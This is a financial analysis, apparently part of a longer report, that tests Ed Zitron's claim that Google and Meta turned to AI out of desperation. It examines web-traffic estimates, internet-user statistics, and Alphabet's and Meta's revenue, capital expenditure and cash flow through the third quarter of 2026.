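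Zitron acknowledges that his figures leave out apps, but says in the newsletter that app use is "unlikely to be a major driver of traffic" for many of the sites. *No More Worlds Left to Conquer*, the version Sherwood published, keeps the warning about apps but drops this reassurance. The reassurance is plausible for Wikipedia, which most people read in a browser. It is hard to believe for Facebook, YouTube or Twitch, which people use heavily on phones and, for the two video sites, on televisions. Even modest app use could distort the trend if it was growing, because each person who switches from the browser to the app looks like a lost visitor.

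### Meta's own user counts

Meta's quarterly results allow a rough check. They show that Facebook's daily users rose 12 percent, from 1.88 billion in March 2021 to 2.11 billion in December 2023. Meta also estimates how many people use at least one of its main apps (Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp) on a given day. That number rose 19 percent, from 2.72 billion in March 2021 to 3.24 billion in March 2024.

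If Meta's count and Similarweb's estimate are both about right, browser visits per daily Facebook user fell by roughly a third. The obvious explanation is that people moved from the browser to the app. They may also have kept visiting every day but fewer times a day. Meta's count wouldn't show that change, because someone who opens Facebook once for a few seconds counts the same as someone who spends the evening there.

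The company-wide figure hides more, because it still includes a teenager who abandons Facebook but messages friends on WhatsApp, which has carried far less advertising. A new user in a poor country also offsets the loss of one in the United States, even though advertisers pay much more to reach the American. As Luu points out, Meta stopped publishing Facebook's monthly users in December 2023. It dropped the separate daily count at the same time, so the total could hide a later decline at Facebook alone.

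Even so, Meta's numbers contradict what Zitron went on to say. In June he acknowledged that visits and users are different, yet in the same paragraph he wrote that "fewer people than ever are actually visiting their platforms". By his November 2024 talk, according to Luu, he was citing a fall in Facebook's monthly users, apparently from Similarweb data. Luu says most outside estimates show that number rising, and accuses Zitron of picking an unusually low estimate. Google and Amazon publish no comparable daily count, so the same check isn't possible for them.

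### How far to trust the estimates

Luu also rejects this kind of evidence in general. In Luu's experience, outside tracking figures are accurate only to a rough order of magnitude, enough to tell a site with a million visits from one with ten million, so Luu's view implies that a reported decline of a few percent is not meaningful evidence.

This goes slightly too far, because an estimate that is always 30 percent too low still gives the correct percentage change. Similarweb defends its data on similar grounds, saying it expects its trends, but not its totals, to match a website's own records.

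That defence holds only if the error stayed about the same size for three years, but Similarweb changed its methods during that time. *Mobile Web Algorithm Update*, by Mizrahi, announced a new algorithm for phone browsers on 22 August, apparently in 2022, in the middle of Zitron's period. Similarweb explained that websites set up their analytics inconsistently, including in how they classify visits from apps. That inconsistency could distort the measured trend for a site whose users are moving to an app.

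Similarweb made a much larger change on 28 July 2024, less than two months after Zitron's essay. It recalculated five years of past data with new algorithms and better filtering of automated visits, and withdrew the old data. Similarweb expected trends for existing websites to stay broadly the same, so the revision doesn't refute Zitron. But nobody can now check his percentages against the dataset he used, or extend his series to 2026 just by adding newer figures.

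Some independent evidence supports Similarweb's estimates, but for sites much smaller than Facebook. Similarweb cites a study by SparkToro, an audience research company, which found Similarweb's estimates closer to websites' own Google Analytics figures than those of two rivals, Semrush and Ahrefs. Similarweb did best on sites with 5,000 to 100,000 users a month. Facebook has about three billion, and outsiders can't check Similarweb's estimate of its browser visits because there is no public record of them.

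The 0.9 percent fall at google.com is too small to mean anything with data this imprecise, and a fall of 5.3 percent over three years isn't much more informative. Measurement error is less likely to explain the 27.7 percent fall at Facebook. Browser visits to Facebook probably did drop a lot, even if the true figure was 20 or 35 percent.

### The missing internet users

Zitron's figure of 100 million new internet users between 2022 and 2023 doesn't match the data available when he wrote. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimated in *Global offline population steadily declines to 2.6 billion people in 2023* (2023) that the number of people online grew by 4.7 percent between 2022 and 2023, up from 3.5 percent the year before. That growth amounts to about 240 million new users, for a total of 5.4 billion.

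The 100 million may instead come from comparing ITU's estimates of the number of people offline, which were 2.7 billion for 2022 and 2.6 billion for 2023. But the number offline falls more slowly than the number online rises, because the world's population is growing. Both estimates are also rounded, so the difference between them has a large margin of error.

Later data were closer to Zitron's number. ITU's *Internet use continues to grow, but universality remains elusive* (2024), published five months after his essay, revised its estimate of growth from 2022 to 2023 down to 2.7 percent, or about 140 million people. So 2023 may have been a slow year, but the report put growth in the following year at 3.4 percent.

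These estimates are too imprecise to support strong conclusions about a single year. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) raised the estimate for 2024 from 5.5 billion to 5.8 billion people, a correction three times as large as the whole increase that Zitron reported. The 2025 figures are also inconsistent. ITU's *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025) announced more than 240 million new users, but the 3.3 percent growth rate in the statistics implies about 190 million. ITU (2026) counts 6.3 billion people online, up from a revised 6.1 billion in 2025. The number of users worldwide still seems to be growing by about 3 percent a year, though that is slow by the standards of the early internet.

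### Saturation and revenue

Zitron's "Max Internet" describes rich countries well. About 93 percent of people in high-income countries are online, the same share as in 2023, and the ITU treats 95 percent as universal because some people will never want to connect. In low-income countries, the share is 32 percent. Most people who are still offline therefore live where advertisers pay least to reach them. To grow in the United States or Germany, a platform has to take users' time from its rivals or earn more from its existing users.

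This limit was visible well before the AI boom, since nine in ten people in high-income countries were already online in 2020, and it could have worried executives for years. But a worry about running out of new users is different from a fall in sales, and the traffic data can't show that sales fell without a figure for revenue per visit.

To earn the same amount from 5.3 percent fewer browser visits, google.com would have to earn 5.6 percent more per visit, or less than 2 percent a year over three years. Amazon.com would need 13 percent more per visit, and Facebook 38 percent. Facebook's figure assumes that its app earns nothing extra, but many of the missing visits probably moved to the app, so the increase it needs is likely smaller.

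Amazon.com further complicates the sum because the shop earns money from orders, so its sales don't fall when a customer browses less but buys the same amount.

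## Google: search revenue, clicks and cash

Browser visits to google.com fell by about 5 percent between 2021 and 2024, on Similarweb's estimates, while Google's revenue from search advertising grew by 33 percent. Alphabet's annual and quarterly reports give the longer record:

| | Search revenue ($ billion) | Growth | Capital expenditure ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 98.1 | 15% | 23.5 |
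| 2020 | 104.1 | 6% | 22.3 |
| 2021 | 149.0 | 43% | 24.6 |
| 2022 | 162.5 | 9% | 31.5 |
| 2023 | 175.0 | 8% | 32.3 |
| 2024 | 198.1 | 13% | 52.5 |
| 2025 | 224.5 | 13% | 91.4 |
| 2026, first nine months | 187.0 | 16% | 132.0 |

Search revenue here means Alphabet's "Google Search & other" line, which includes advertisements in Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play app store. The capital expenditure figures are for all of Alphabet.

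### The slump of 2022 and 2023

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, during the weakest stretch for search since the spring of 2020.

| Quarter | Search revenue growth | Capital expenditure ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2022 | 4% | 7.3 |
| Q4 2022 | −2% | 7.6 |
| Q1 2023 | 2% | 6.3 |
| Q2 2023 | 5% | 6.9 |
| Q3 2023 | 11% | 8.1 |
| Q4 2023 | 13% | 11.0 |
| Q1 2024 | 14% | 12.0 |

The slowdown did come first, as Zitron's theory requires. RTTNews' *Alphabet Q3 Results Miss Street View As YouTube Ad Revenues Drop* reports that Alphabet's profit fell to $13.9 billion in the third quarter of 2022, from $18.9 billion a year earlier. Search had grown by 43 percent the year before, advertisers were cutting their budgets, and a strong dollar reduced the value of foreign sales. Alphabet said its total revenue would have grown by 11 percent rather than 6 if exchange rates had not moved. None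 of this suggests that people had stopped using Google, but executives could not know at the time how long the slump would last.

*The New York Times* reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Google announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023 and its own chatbot, Bard, in February. The slump may well have added to Google's hurry, but the code red came three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, which suggests that ChatGPT was the main cause.

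Alphabet's spending on data centres rose after search growth had recovered. Its capital expenditure was lower in the first half of 2023 than in the first half of 2022, and it passed $10 billion a quarter only at the end of 2023, when search was growing by 13 percent. Companies order buildings and chips months before they pay for them, so some of the decisions may date from the spring of 2023, when growth was still about 5 percent. The timing gives Zitron's claim little other support. Capital expenditure nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, and more than doubled again in the first nine months of 2026, while search growth was rising. By July 2024, when Pichai told investors that investing too little was the greater risk, search had grown by more than 10 percent for four quarters in a row.

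### The 2019 dispute over search quality

Zitron dates Google's trouble to early 2019. His April 2024 newsletter *The Man Who Killed Google Search* uses internal emails made public as exhibits in the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google. These emails are his best evidence of what executives at any of these companies feared.

In February 2019, managers of Google's search advertising declared a "code yellow", an alarm that moves engineers onto an urgent problem, because revenue was on track to miss its target that quarter. One cause they listed was that the number of searches was growing more slowly than forecast. Ben Gomes, then head of search, complained that search was "getting too close to the money". When the alarm ended in March, Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of advertising, pointed out that engineers had made up the revenue shortfall by earning more from each search,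 and that the number of searches was still weak. In a draft reply, Gomes wrote that Google could easily get people to search more by switching off spelling correction or ranking improvements, but that he was deeply uncomfortable with doing so. Raghavan replaced Gomes as head of search in June 2020.

Zitron concludes that Google let its results get worse to make its numbers grow. He suspects that a March 2019 change to the ranking system let low-quality sites back in, and he points to a redesign that made advertisements harder to tell from ordinary results. Google told the trade site Search Engine Roundtable that the claim about the ranking change was baseless speculation and that its advertising systems do not affect unpaid results. The emails Zitron quotes don't settle the matter, because Gomes was listing things he thought Google should not do.

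Luu agrees that search has serious quality problems and that Google has increasingly put revenue ahead of its users. But the Google search engineers who commented on the essay did not seem to see Raghavan as a major cause, let alone the only one, and Luu describes a long fight with many people on every side. Luu's main objection is that if worse results raise revenue, they can't explain why Google would be desperate for growth in 2024. At most, Zitron's story predicts that users will eventually leave.

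Luu is right about revenue, but doesn't address the strongest evidence for Zitron in the emails. In early 2019 Google was short of searches and met its target by earning more from each one. That pattern should worry Pantry's owners. If it had continued at Google, revenue could have looked healthy for years while the business weakened. But one bad quarter is weak evidence of such a decline. Search revenue grew by 15 percent in 2019, and by 2026 most of its growth came from extra clicks rather than higher prices.

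### Safari searches and the Gemini target

In May 2025, testimony in the same antitrust case sounded like the start of that decline. Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, said searches in Safari, Apple's browser, had fallen in April for the first time, and he blamed people's growing use of AI services. Alphabet's shares lost about 7 percent that day. Google answered within hours that its total number of searches was still growing, including searches from Apple devices.

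Both statements can be true. If someone stops searching in Safari and uses Google's own app on the same iPhone, Apple no longer counts their searches but Google still does, just as Similarweb stopped counting Facebook users who moved to the app. Both companies also had reasons to present the facts as they did. Google had paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be Safari's default search engine, and the court was deciding whether to ban such payments. A ban would have seemed less necessary if AI was already taking Google's users. Google wanted to calm its shareholders, and it published no figures with its answer.

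Whatever happened in Safari, Google's search revenue grew faster each quarter over the following year. Pichai reported growth of 12 percent in the second quarter of 2025, 15 percent in the third and 17 percent in the fourth (*Q4 earnings call*). Growth reached 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 (*Q1 2026 earnings call*, 2026). Pichai (2025) credited Google's new AI features with speeding up the growth in searches, though Google has an interest in saying that about its own product.

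Google was also building the Gemini assistant, a direct competitor to ChatGPT. Gemini easily beat the target that Zitron had mocked, 500 million users by the end of 2025. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) reported more than 650 million monthly users in October, and its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* reported more than 750 million. The count reached 950 million by July 2026, according to Pichai's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), and 1 billion by October.

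Luu credits the programmer Dennis Snell with pointing out that this mockery contradicts Zitron's claim that Google was forcing AI into everything. The criticism mostly holds, because Zitron called the target absurd when Google's reach gave it an obvious way to meet it. He could reply that a company can be both desperate and bad at its job, or that putting Gemini into Gmail doesn't make anyone open the Gemini app.

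Luu goes further and argues that a truly desperate Google would have pushed the number of monthly Gemini users above a billion. That argument is weaker now, since the number passed a billion within a year. Neither 750 million nor a billion users is strong evidence about whether Google is desperate. Google ships Gemini on Android phones, so the count reflects promotion as well as demand, and a monthly user may have opened the app only once. The count also doesn't measure the health of the old business, which depends on people clicking advertisements.

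### The third quarter of 2026

*Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (Xinhua, 2026) gives most of the headline figures for July to September. *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (Cobb, 2026) gives the YouTube figure. *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives revenue for what Google calls its Network, the advertisements it places on other companies' sites and apps.

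| | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 63.35 | 12% |
| YouTube advertising | 11.2 | 9% |
| Network | 7.45 | 1% |
| Subscriptions, apps and devices | 14.3 | 11% |
| Google Cloud | 30.71 | 103% |
| Alphabet | 127.58 | 25% |

Alphabet's 25 percent growth overstates how well the old products did. About three-fifths of the extra revenue came from Google Cloud, which was not part of the core business before 2023 and made its first operating profit in the first quarter of that year. Cloud revenue rose from $8.4 billion in the third quarter of 2023 to $11.4 billion a year later, according to TipRanks' *Alphabet sees Q4 capital expenditures similar to levels in Q3*, then to $15.2 billion and $30.7 billion. Some of the latest jump comes from AI companies that rent Google's computers. Google has also begun selling complete systems built around its TPU AI chips. In March 2026 it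 bought the security company Wiz for $29.5 billion, and Wiz's sales now count as Cloud revenue.

The three kinds of advertising together grew by about 10.5 percent, just above the threshold implied by Zitron's phrase about "double-digit" growth. Search alone grew faster. Both rates are well above any likely inflation. Google may still be losing market share. In 2024 the research firm eMarketer forecast that Google would take less than half of American spending on search advertisements in 2025, for the first time in more than a decade, mainly because Amazon was selling more of them. This is a weakness in the core business but not a sign that it is failing, because a business can lose share in a growing market for a long time without shrinking.

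Year-on-year growth in search revenue slowed sharply in 2026, from 19 percent in the first quarter to 17 percent in the second and 12 percent in the third. Part of the slowdown came from a harder comparison, because growth had sped up in late 2025. Two-year growth slowed much less, from 31 percent in the first quarter to 30 percent in the second and 28 percent in the third. But search revenue barely changed between the second and third quarters of 2026, whereas it had risen by 2 to 4 percent between those quarters in each of the previous three years.

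Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 percent the next day, erasing nearly $500 billion of market value. This seems to support Zitron's third step, that investors punish companies whose growth disappoints, fairly well, since search was still growing faster than most large businesses ever do. But TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026) also reports bad news besides slower search growth: earnings per share of $2.12 against an expected $3.01, partly because of an $8.7 billion loss on investments, and a plan to raise capital expenditure significantly again in 2027. If Alphabet was spending on AI to please its shareholders, the spending was no longer having that effect by October.

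### More searches, fewer clicks for each

Alphabet's quarterly report to regulators splits search growth into volume and price. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, gives the figures. Paid clicks, meaning clicks on advertisements, rose by 8 percent from a year earlier, and the average price of a click rose by 4 percent:

1.08 × 1.04 = 1.123

Search revenue grew 12 percent, with about two-thirds of the growth coming from clicks. In the second quarter, clicks had risen by 13 percent and the price per click by 3 percent (Alphabet, 2026), so the whole slowdown came from clicks. Google did not need large price increases to grow in either quarter, which is consistent with a healthy core business, but the slowdown in clicks is less encouraging.

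Click counts are also hard to interpret. Advertisements that look more like search results, as in Luu's story about the Google engineer, probably attract extra clicks, so some of the 8 percent could come from pushing existing users to click more ads rather than from more people searching. The average price per click is just as hard to interpret, because it changes when a larger share of clicks comes from poorer countries or from phones, even if no advertiser pays a different rate.

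The number of searches would help separate these explanations, but Pichai said only that searches grew faster than at any time in five years. If they grew by 10 percent, clicks per search fell by about 2 percent, and if they grew by 15 percent, clicks per search fell by 6 percent. Because searches sped up while clicks slowed down, the year-over-year change in clicks per search was lower than in the spring. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Google was getting ever more out of each visit. In this quarter, at least, Google had the opposite problem from the one Raghavan described in 2019.

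Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, partly blamed AI Mode, a version of search that answers in full sentences and takes follow-up questions. Google earns less per query there than in ordinary search. He also mentioned exchange rates and changes in advertisers' spending. AI Overviews, Google's other main AI feature in search, puts a written summary above the usual results. Earnings on those searches seem to be holding up better, and PPC Land (2026) reports that Schindler called them encouraging in July.

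Schindler defends AI Mode by saying that most of its queries are "incremental", meaning that people would not otherwise have made them. Search revenue could still fall even if that is true. Suppose Google handles 100 ordinary searches that earn $1 each, then adds AI Mode, which gets 20 queries that earn 25 cents each. If six of those queries replace ordinary searches, revenue falls from $100 to $99, even though the other 14 are incremental.

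| AI Mode queries that replace an ordinary search | Total revenue | Average revenue per query |
|---|---|---|
| None | $105 | 88 cents |
| 5 of 20 | $100 | 87 cents |
| 8 of 20 | $97 | 87 cents |
| All 20 | $85 | 85 cents |

With 8 replacements, 60 percent of the AI Mode queries are new, so Schindler's statement would be true, but Google would still lose revenue. The break-even point depends on how much an AI Mode query earns. If it earns a quarter as much as an ordinary search, Google loses revenue when more than a quarter of AI Mode queries are replacements. Google has not published what an AI Mode query earns or what share of them are replacements. Average revenue per query doesn't show whether AI Mode queries add to ordinary searches or replace them, because it falls by a similar amount in both cases.

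Search revenue rose by 12 percent, so any such losses were smaller than the gains elsewhere. Without AI Mode, some of its users might have taken their questions to ChatGPT, and Google would have earned nothing from them. A company can sensibly accept a product that earns it less in order to keep a customer. But AI Mode doesn't fit well with Zitron's account, in which a company turns to AI for growth because its old product has stagnated. Search was already growing quickly, and AI Mode slowed that growth, at least for now.

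The strain that Zitron describes is clearer in the Network. Google showed 14 percent fewer advertisements on partner sites and apps than a year earlier and earned 14 percent more for each. Together, those changes imply that revenue fell by about 2 percent, but it rose by 1.4 percent. Rounding can't explain the gap, so the two measures probably don't cover all of the Network's revenue. Even so, Google is making up for lost volume with higher prices. AdSense, which serves websites, is shrinking, while AdMob, which serves apps, is growing.

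AI answers may be contributing to the Network's decline, since someone who reads a summary on Google has less reason to visit the site it came from, but the figures don't separate that effect from the general move to apps. The Network is a small part of Alphabet's business. It brought in less than 6 percent of revenue, and Google passes most of that money on to its partners.

### Profit and cash

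Alphabet's operating income rose by 30 percent to $40.6 billion, partly because a $3.5 billion European fine had reduced profit a year earlier. Without that fine, growth would have been 17 percent, or nearly 20 percent if we also exclude a $1.0 billion charge in 2026 for two newer European fines. Much of the rise came from Google Cloud, whose operating income tripled from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion.

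Alphabet does not publish a profit for search alone. The nearest figure is the operating income of Google Services, the division that includes everything in the table above except Cloud. This figure is also a rough measure of profit before AI costs. It excludes Alphabet's shared AI research, which is in a separate category that lost $5.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $3.4 billion, but it includes the cost of the computers that produce AI answers. Services' operating income rose 22 percent to $80.1 billion in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter it was $39.2 billion, up 17 percent from a year earlier, but only 6 to 8 percent excluding fines. The old business was therefore still increasing its profit while bearing part of the cost of AI, though much more slowly than in the spring.

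The cash figures look far worse. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports record capital expenditure of $51.4 billion and free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that operating cash flow fell by 13 percent to $42.3 billion, so capital expenditure came to 121 percent of operating cash flow. Free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row.

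A fall in operating cash flow is the warning sign in the fifth test, but this fall came from *working capital*, the money tied up in running a business day to day, such as unsold goods and customers' unpaid bills. Working capital absorbed $17.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly twice the shortfall in free cash flow, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier. If working capital had not changed during the quarter, free cash flow would have been about $8.4 billion, still small for a company of this size.

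Some of that $17.4 billion had nothing to do with search or AI. In July Alphabet paid $5.2 billion for a 2018 European fine over Android, which is more than half the shortfall. Other parts belong to the AI expansion. Alphabet put $3.2 billion into inventory during the quarter, and its inventory has grown from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion since the end of 2025. Alphabet doesn't explain the growth, which coincides with its first sales of TPU systems. The largest item, a $7.8 billion increase in "other assets", is harder to interpret.

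Most of this evens out over a longer period. In the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet's operating cash flow rose by 13 percent to $127.1 billion, enough to cover about 96 percent of its $132.0 billion in capital expenditure. In contrast to IBM during its decline, Alphabet's cash flow is growing, and its spending is growing even faster.

Google's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, less than a sixth of its capital expenditure. Because the cost of servers is spread over several years, most of that spending has not yet been deducted from profit. Rising depreciation will hold down operating income over the next few years even if search does well.

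Alphabet raised far more outside money than it needed to cover the gap. In the third quarter it borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes and raised $12.4 billion by selling new shares. In June it had raised $49.6 billion from ordinary shares and preferred stock that later converts into them, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. Alphabet said it would use the June money for general purposes, including building AI infrastructure. The third-quarter shares probably came from a separate programme, meant mainly to cover taxes on employees' stock awards. Alphabet bought back no shares in the second or third quarter. At the end of June it held $242.5 billion in cash and securities that it could sell quickly.

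With that much in the bank, Alphabet can pay its current bills. It is selling shares to prepare for much larger ones. Alphabet expects to spend between $195 billion and $205 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, up from an initial plan of $175 billion to $185 billion. That leaves $63 billion to $73 billion for the last three months of the year. By September it had also promised to buy $924.4 billion of chips, servers, electricity and other supplies over the coming years, about $113 billion more than in June. The total is more than five years of operating cash flow at the 2026 pace.

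Alphabet also had a backlog of $567.7 billion in payments promised by customers, including $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns. If those customers fail to pay, Alphabet will have to cover more of its commitments with advertising revenue, and could end up spending money from a search business that is healthy today on data centres it didn't need.

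## Meta: from falling revenue in 2022 to fast growth

Meta's results in 2022 fit Zitron's theory. Its annual revenue fell for the first time, its operating income dropped by 38 percent, and it lost $13.7 billion on the metaverse. But the slump was short, and by the time Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, its revenue was growing by more than 20 percent a year.

| $ billion | Revenue | Growth | Operating income | Reality Labs loss | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
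|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 86.0 | 22% | 32.7 | 6.6 | 15.7 | 23.0 |
| 2021 | 117.9 | 37% | 46.8 | 10.2 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
| 2022 | 116.6 | −1% | 28.9 | 13.7 | 32.0 | 18.4 |
| 2023 | 134.9 | 16% | 46.8 | 16.1 | 28.1 | 43.0 |
| 2024 | 164.5 | 22% | 69.4 | 17.7 | 39.2 | 52.1 |
| 2025 | 201.0 | 22% | 83.3 | 19.2 | 72.2 | 43.6 |
| 2026, first nine months | 181.7 | 29% | 54.6 | 12.8 | 85.8 | 11.0 |

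Reality Labs is the division that makes Meta's headsets, smart glasses and virtual worlds. Its loss is already included in operating income. Growth in the first half of 2026 was 30 percent.

### What went wrong in 2022

In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and many people refused. For example, a shoe shop might advertise on Instagram. Before the change, the shop's app could send Meta a record of which viewers bought shoes, and Meta could look for similar people to show the advertisement to. Without those records, Meta chooses viewers who are less likely to buy, and the shop can't tell whether its advertisement worked, so it offers less for the next one.

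David Wehner, then Meta's finance chief, told investors in February 2022 that Apple's changes would cost the company about $10 billion that year. If he was right, revenue would have grown by about 7 percent without them. A year later, his successor, Susan Li, was still calling the changes "an absolute headwind", according to AdExchanger, though by then Meta's revenue was being compared with that of a year they had also affected.

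Besides the problem with Apple, Meta (2022) warned in its February 2022 outlook of more competition for people's time, advertisers with tighter budgets, and a shift towards Reels, its short videos, which earned less than older formats. The strong dollar also reduced revenue. Meta (2023) calculated that revenue would have grown by 4 percent in 2022 if exchange rates had not moved. Marketing Dive noted that reported revenue fell in each of the last three quarters of the year.

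Meta showed 18 percent more advertisements in 2022 than in 2021 but earned 16 percent less for each, which reduced its advertising revenue by about 1 percent (1.18 × 0.84 = 0.99). Its daily users were still increasing, so its problem differed from the one in Zitron's first two steps, where a platform runs out of visitors.

The slump was still serious. American consumer prices rose about 8 percent that year, so Meta's sales shrank in real terms even without the currency effect. Operating income from the apps alone fell 25 percent, to $42.7 billion, which accounts for four-fifths of the fall in company profit. Growing losses at Reality Labs account for the rest. If the slump had lasted several years, Meta's core business would have met the definition of failing.

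### The metaverse came before the slump

Reality Labs lost $4.5 billion in 2019 and $6.6 billion in 2020. Facebook had bought the headset maker Oculus in 2014, and it renamed itself Meta in October 2021. Revenue grew by 37 percent that year, so falling sales can't explain the original bet on headsets. Fear of Apple's control might explain part of it, because the renaming came six months after Apple's privacy change, and a company that sells its own headsets depends less on Apple's rules.

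Meta didn't drop the metaverse when sales fell, either. After the worst quarterly metaverse loss, Zuckerberg told investors, "Our priorities haven't changed since last year" (Fortune, 2023). The annual loss grew every year from 2019 to 2025, whether Meta's revenue grew by 37 percent or fell by 1 percent. This suggests that the state of the advertising business had little effect on how much Zuckerberg spent on headsets.

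Reality Labs lost about $101 billion in total from 2019 to September 2026. Its revenue in 2025 was $2.2 billion, less than in 2021. *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that Meta expects the division to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. Zitron's criticism of the metaverse as a product has held up well, but the spending is evidence against his conclusion about motive, because Meta spent heavily on a doubtful new market while its old business was booming.

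Meta built up its AI computing twice, which complicates the timing of the spending. Capital expenditure rose by two-thirds in 2022. Meta had said in advance that much of the increase would go to AI for its existing apps, and it said that Reality Labs was not a significant reason for the increase. It had set that budget before revenue fell but after Apple's change. Meta needed better predictions to make up for the data it had lost, so the spending looks like an attempt to repair its old product.

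Meta responded to the slump by cutting back. It laid off about 11,000 people in November 2022, cancelled several data centre projects at a cost of $1.3 billion, and in February 2023 lowered its planned capital expenditure for the year from $34–37 billion to $30–33 billion. It ended up spending $28.1 billion. Zuckerberg also set up a product group for generative AI that February, when the company was barely out of the slump, so Zitron's explanation could apply to that decision. But the much larger spending came later, with capital expenditure nearly doubling in 2025 after two years of fast growth.

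### The settlement and the cost of AI

Meta's revenue rose by 26 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but its operating income fell by 37 percent (Meta, 2026). Most of the contrast comes from a $9.89 billion charge for a case, settled in August, over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that 48 states took part.

| $ billion | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Q3 2026 without the settlement |
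|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 51.2 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Costs | 30.7 | 51.6 | 41.7 |
| Operating income | 20.5 | 13.0 | 22.9 |
| Operating margin | 40% | 20% | 35% |

Without the settlement, operating income would have risen by 11 percent, still less than half as fast as revenue, because other costs rose by 36 percent. If Meta had kept its 40 percent margin, it would have earned about $3 billion more.

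AI probably accounts for most of that $3 billion. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li said costs were rising mainly because of pay for technical staff (particularly AI specialists), depreciation, data centre running costs, rented cloud computing, legal costs and fees for using other companies' AI models. Meta was spending more on all this even though it had 66,775 employees at the end of September, 15 percent fewer than a year earlier.

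Leaving out the settlement helps when comparing two quarters, but it makes the old business look slightly too good. The states sued over how Instagram and Facebook treat teenagers, so the payment is arguably a delayed cost of earning advertising revenue. Meta also agreed to keep children under 13 off both apps, so it may lose some users. Meta keeps facing other legal charges, including one of $2.4 billion in the second quarter, and on the day of the third-quarter results a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Meta plans to appeal.

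Meta's forecasts imply that its operating income will fall in 2026 for the first time since 2022. The company expects revenue of $254.7 billion to $257.7 billion and costs of $175 billion to $179 billion, which would leave operating income of $76 billion to $83 billion, compared with $83.3 billion in 2025. In July, Meta still expected to beat the 2025 figure. The settlement is larger than the entire expected drop in operating income.

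Meta's profit before AI costs, the third of the five tests, is impossible to calculate exactly. The nearest figure is the apps' operating income, which excludes Reality Labs but counts most of the AI spending as a cost. It rose by 8 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Meta (2026). Over the same period, company-wide research and development costs rose by $14.3 billion, or 57 percent. If half of that increase went to AI products that earn little so far, the apps' profit would have grown by about 23 percent without that spending. Adding back the entire increase would be wrong, because some of the AI makes the advertisements work better and is an ordinary cost of selling them.

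### Ranking AI and generative AI

Meta has for many years used *ranking AI* to choose which posts and advertisements to show people, based on predictions of how likely they are to watch, click or buy. *Generative AI* produces something new, such as text, a picture or a series of actions on the user's behalf. Meta's main generative product is Muse, a personal agent launched in August 2026. Zitron's claim is about generative AI, and the money Meta makes from ranking isn't evidence that its generative products are succeeding.

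Meta published these results for ranking in the second quarter of 2026:

- A group of improvements to advertising on Facebook raised clicks by 8.3 percent and *conversions*, meaning purchases or other actions the advertiser wanted, by 15.7 percent.
- A new version of the system that ranks Reels raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15 percent. Meta described it as the largest single improvement it had released for Reels.
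- Early trials of large language models (the technology behind chatbots) for understanding what users like raised conversions inside advertised apps by 1 percent on Instagram.

Li did not say how Meta had measured these effects or what it had compared them with. The usual method is to give a new system to some users, leave others on the old one, and compare the two groups. That works well for clicks but less well for revenue. If an advertiser has a fixed budget of $100 and the new system finds better customers in one group, more of the $100 goes to that group and less to the other. The test would show higher revenue from the first group even though Meta still receives $100 in total. An advertiser who is happy with the results may raise the budget, but the test alone doesn't show by how much.

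In October Meta reported that advertisers who used its AI business assistant's recommendations got nearly 5 percent more conversions at the same cost per conversion, and spent 9 percent more than similar businesses that didn't use them, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). The two figures probably come from separate comparisons, since 5 percent more conversions at an unchanged cost per conversion should mean only 5 percent more spending. Businesses that follow the assistant's advice may also have already been planning to advertise more.

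Meta has not said how much of its revenue growth comes from AI. Its closest figure is revenue from ads bought through Advantage+, its automated tools for running advertising campaigns. This revenue reached an annual rate of $75 billion in mid-2026, up from $60 billion in autumn 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*. But that total counts everything advertisers buy with the tools, including ads they used to set up by hand.

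Outside analysts mostly accept Meta's explanation. Sharma and Kyal (2026), in *Meta postQ*, credit AI with improving both engagement and ad targeting, but analysts can't isolate the effect of AI from a company's results. Advertisers can test whether their own campaigns sell more, but only Meta can switch off a ranking system for some of its users and measure the effect on its total revenue. Revenue did grow, and Meta's explanation is plausible because prices per advertisement recovered while it was improving its predictions. However, outsiders have to rely on Meta's own account of how much AI contributed.

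Meta's generative AI products earn very little so far. Revenue from Muse, AI subscriptions and companies that pay to use Meta's models should appear in the apps' "other revenue", which was about $1.1 billion in the third quarter, or 1.7 percent of the company's revenue. A large part of that probably comes from businesses paying to send WhatsApp messages, which Meta named as a main source of growth in other revenue in the second quarter.

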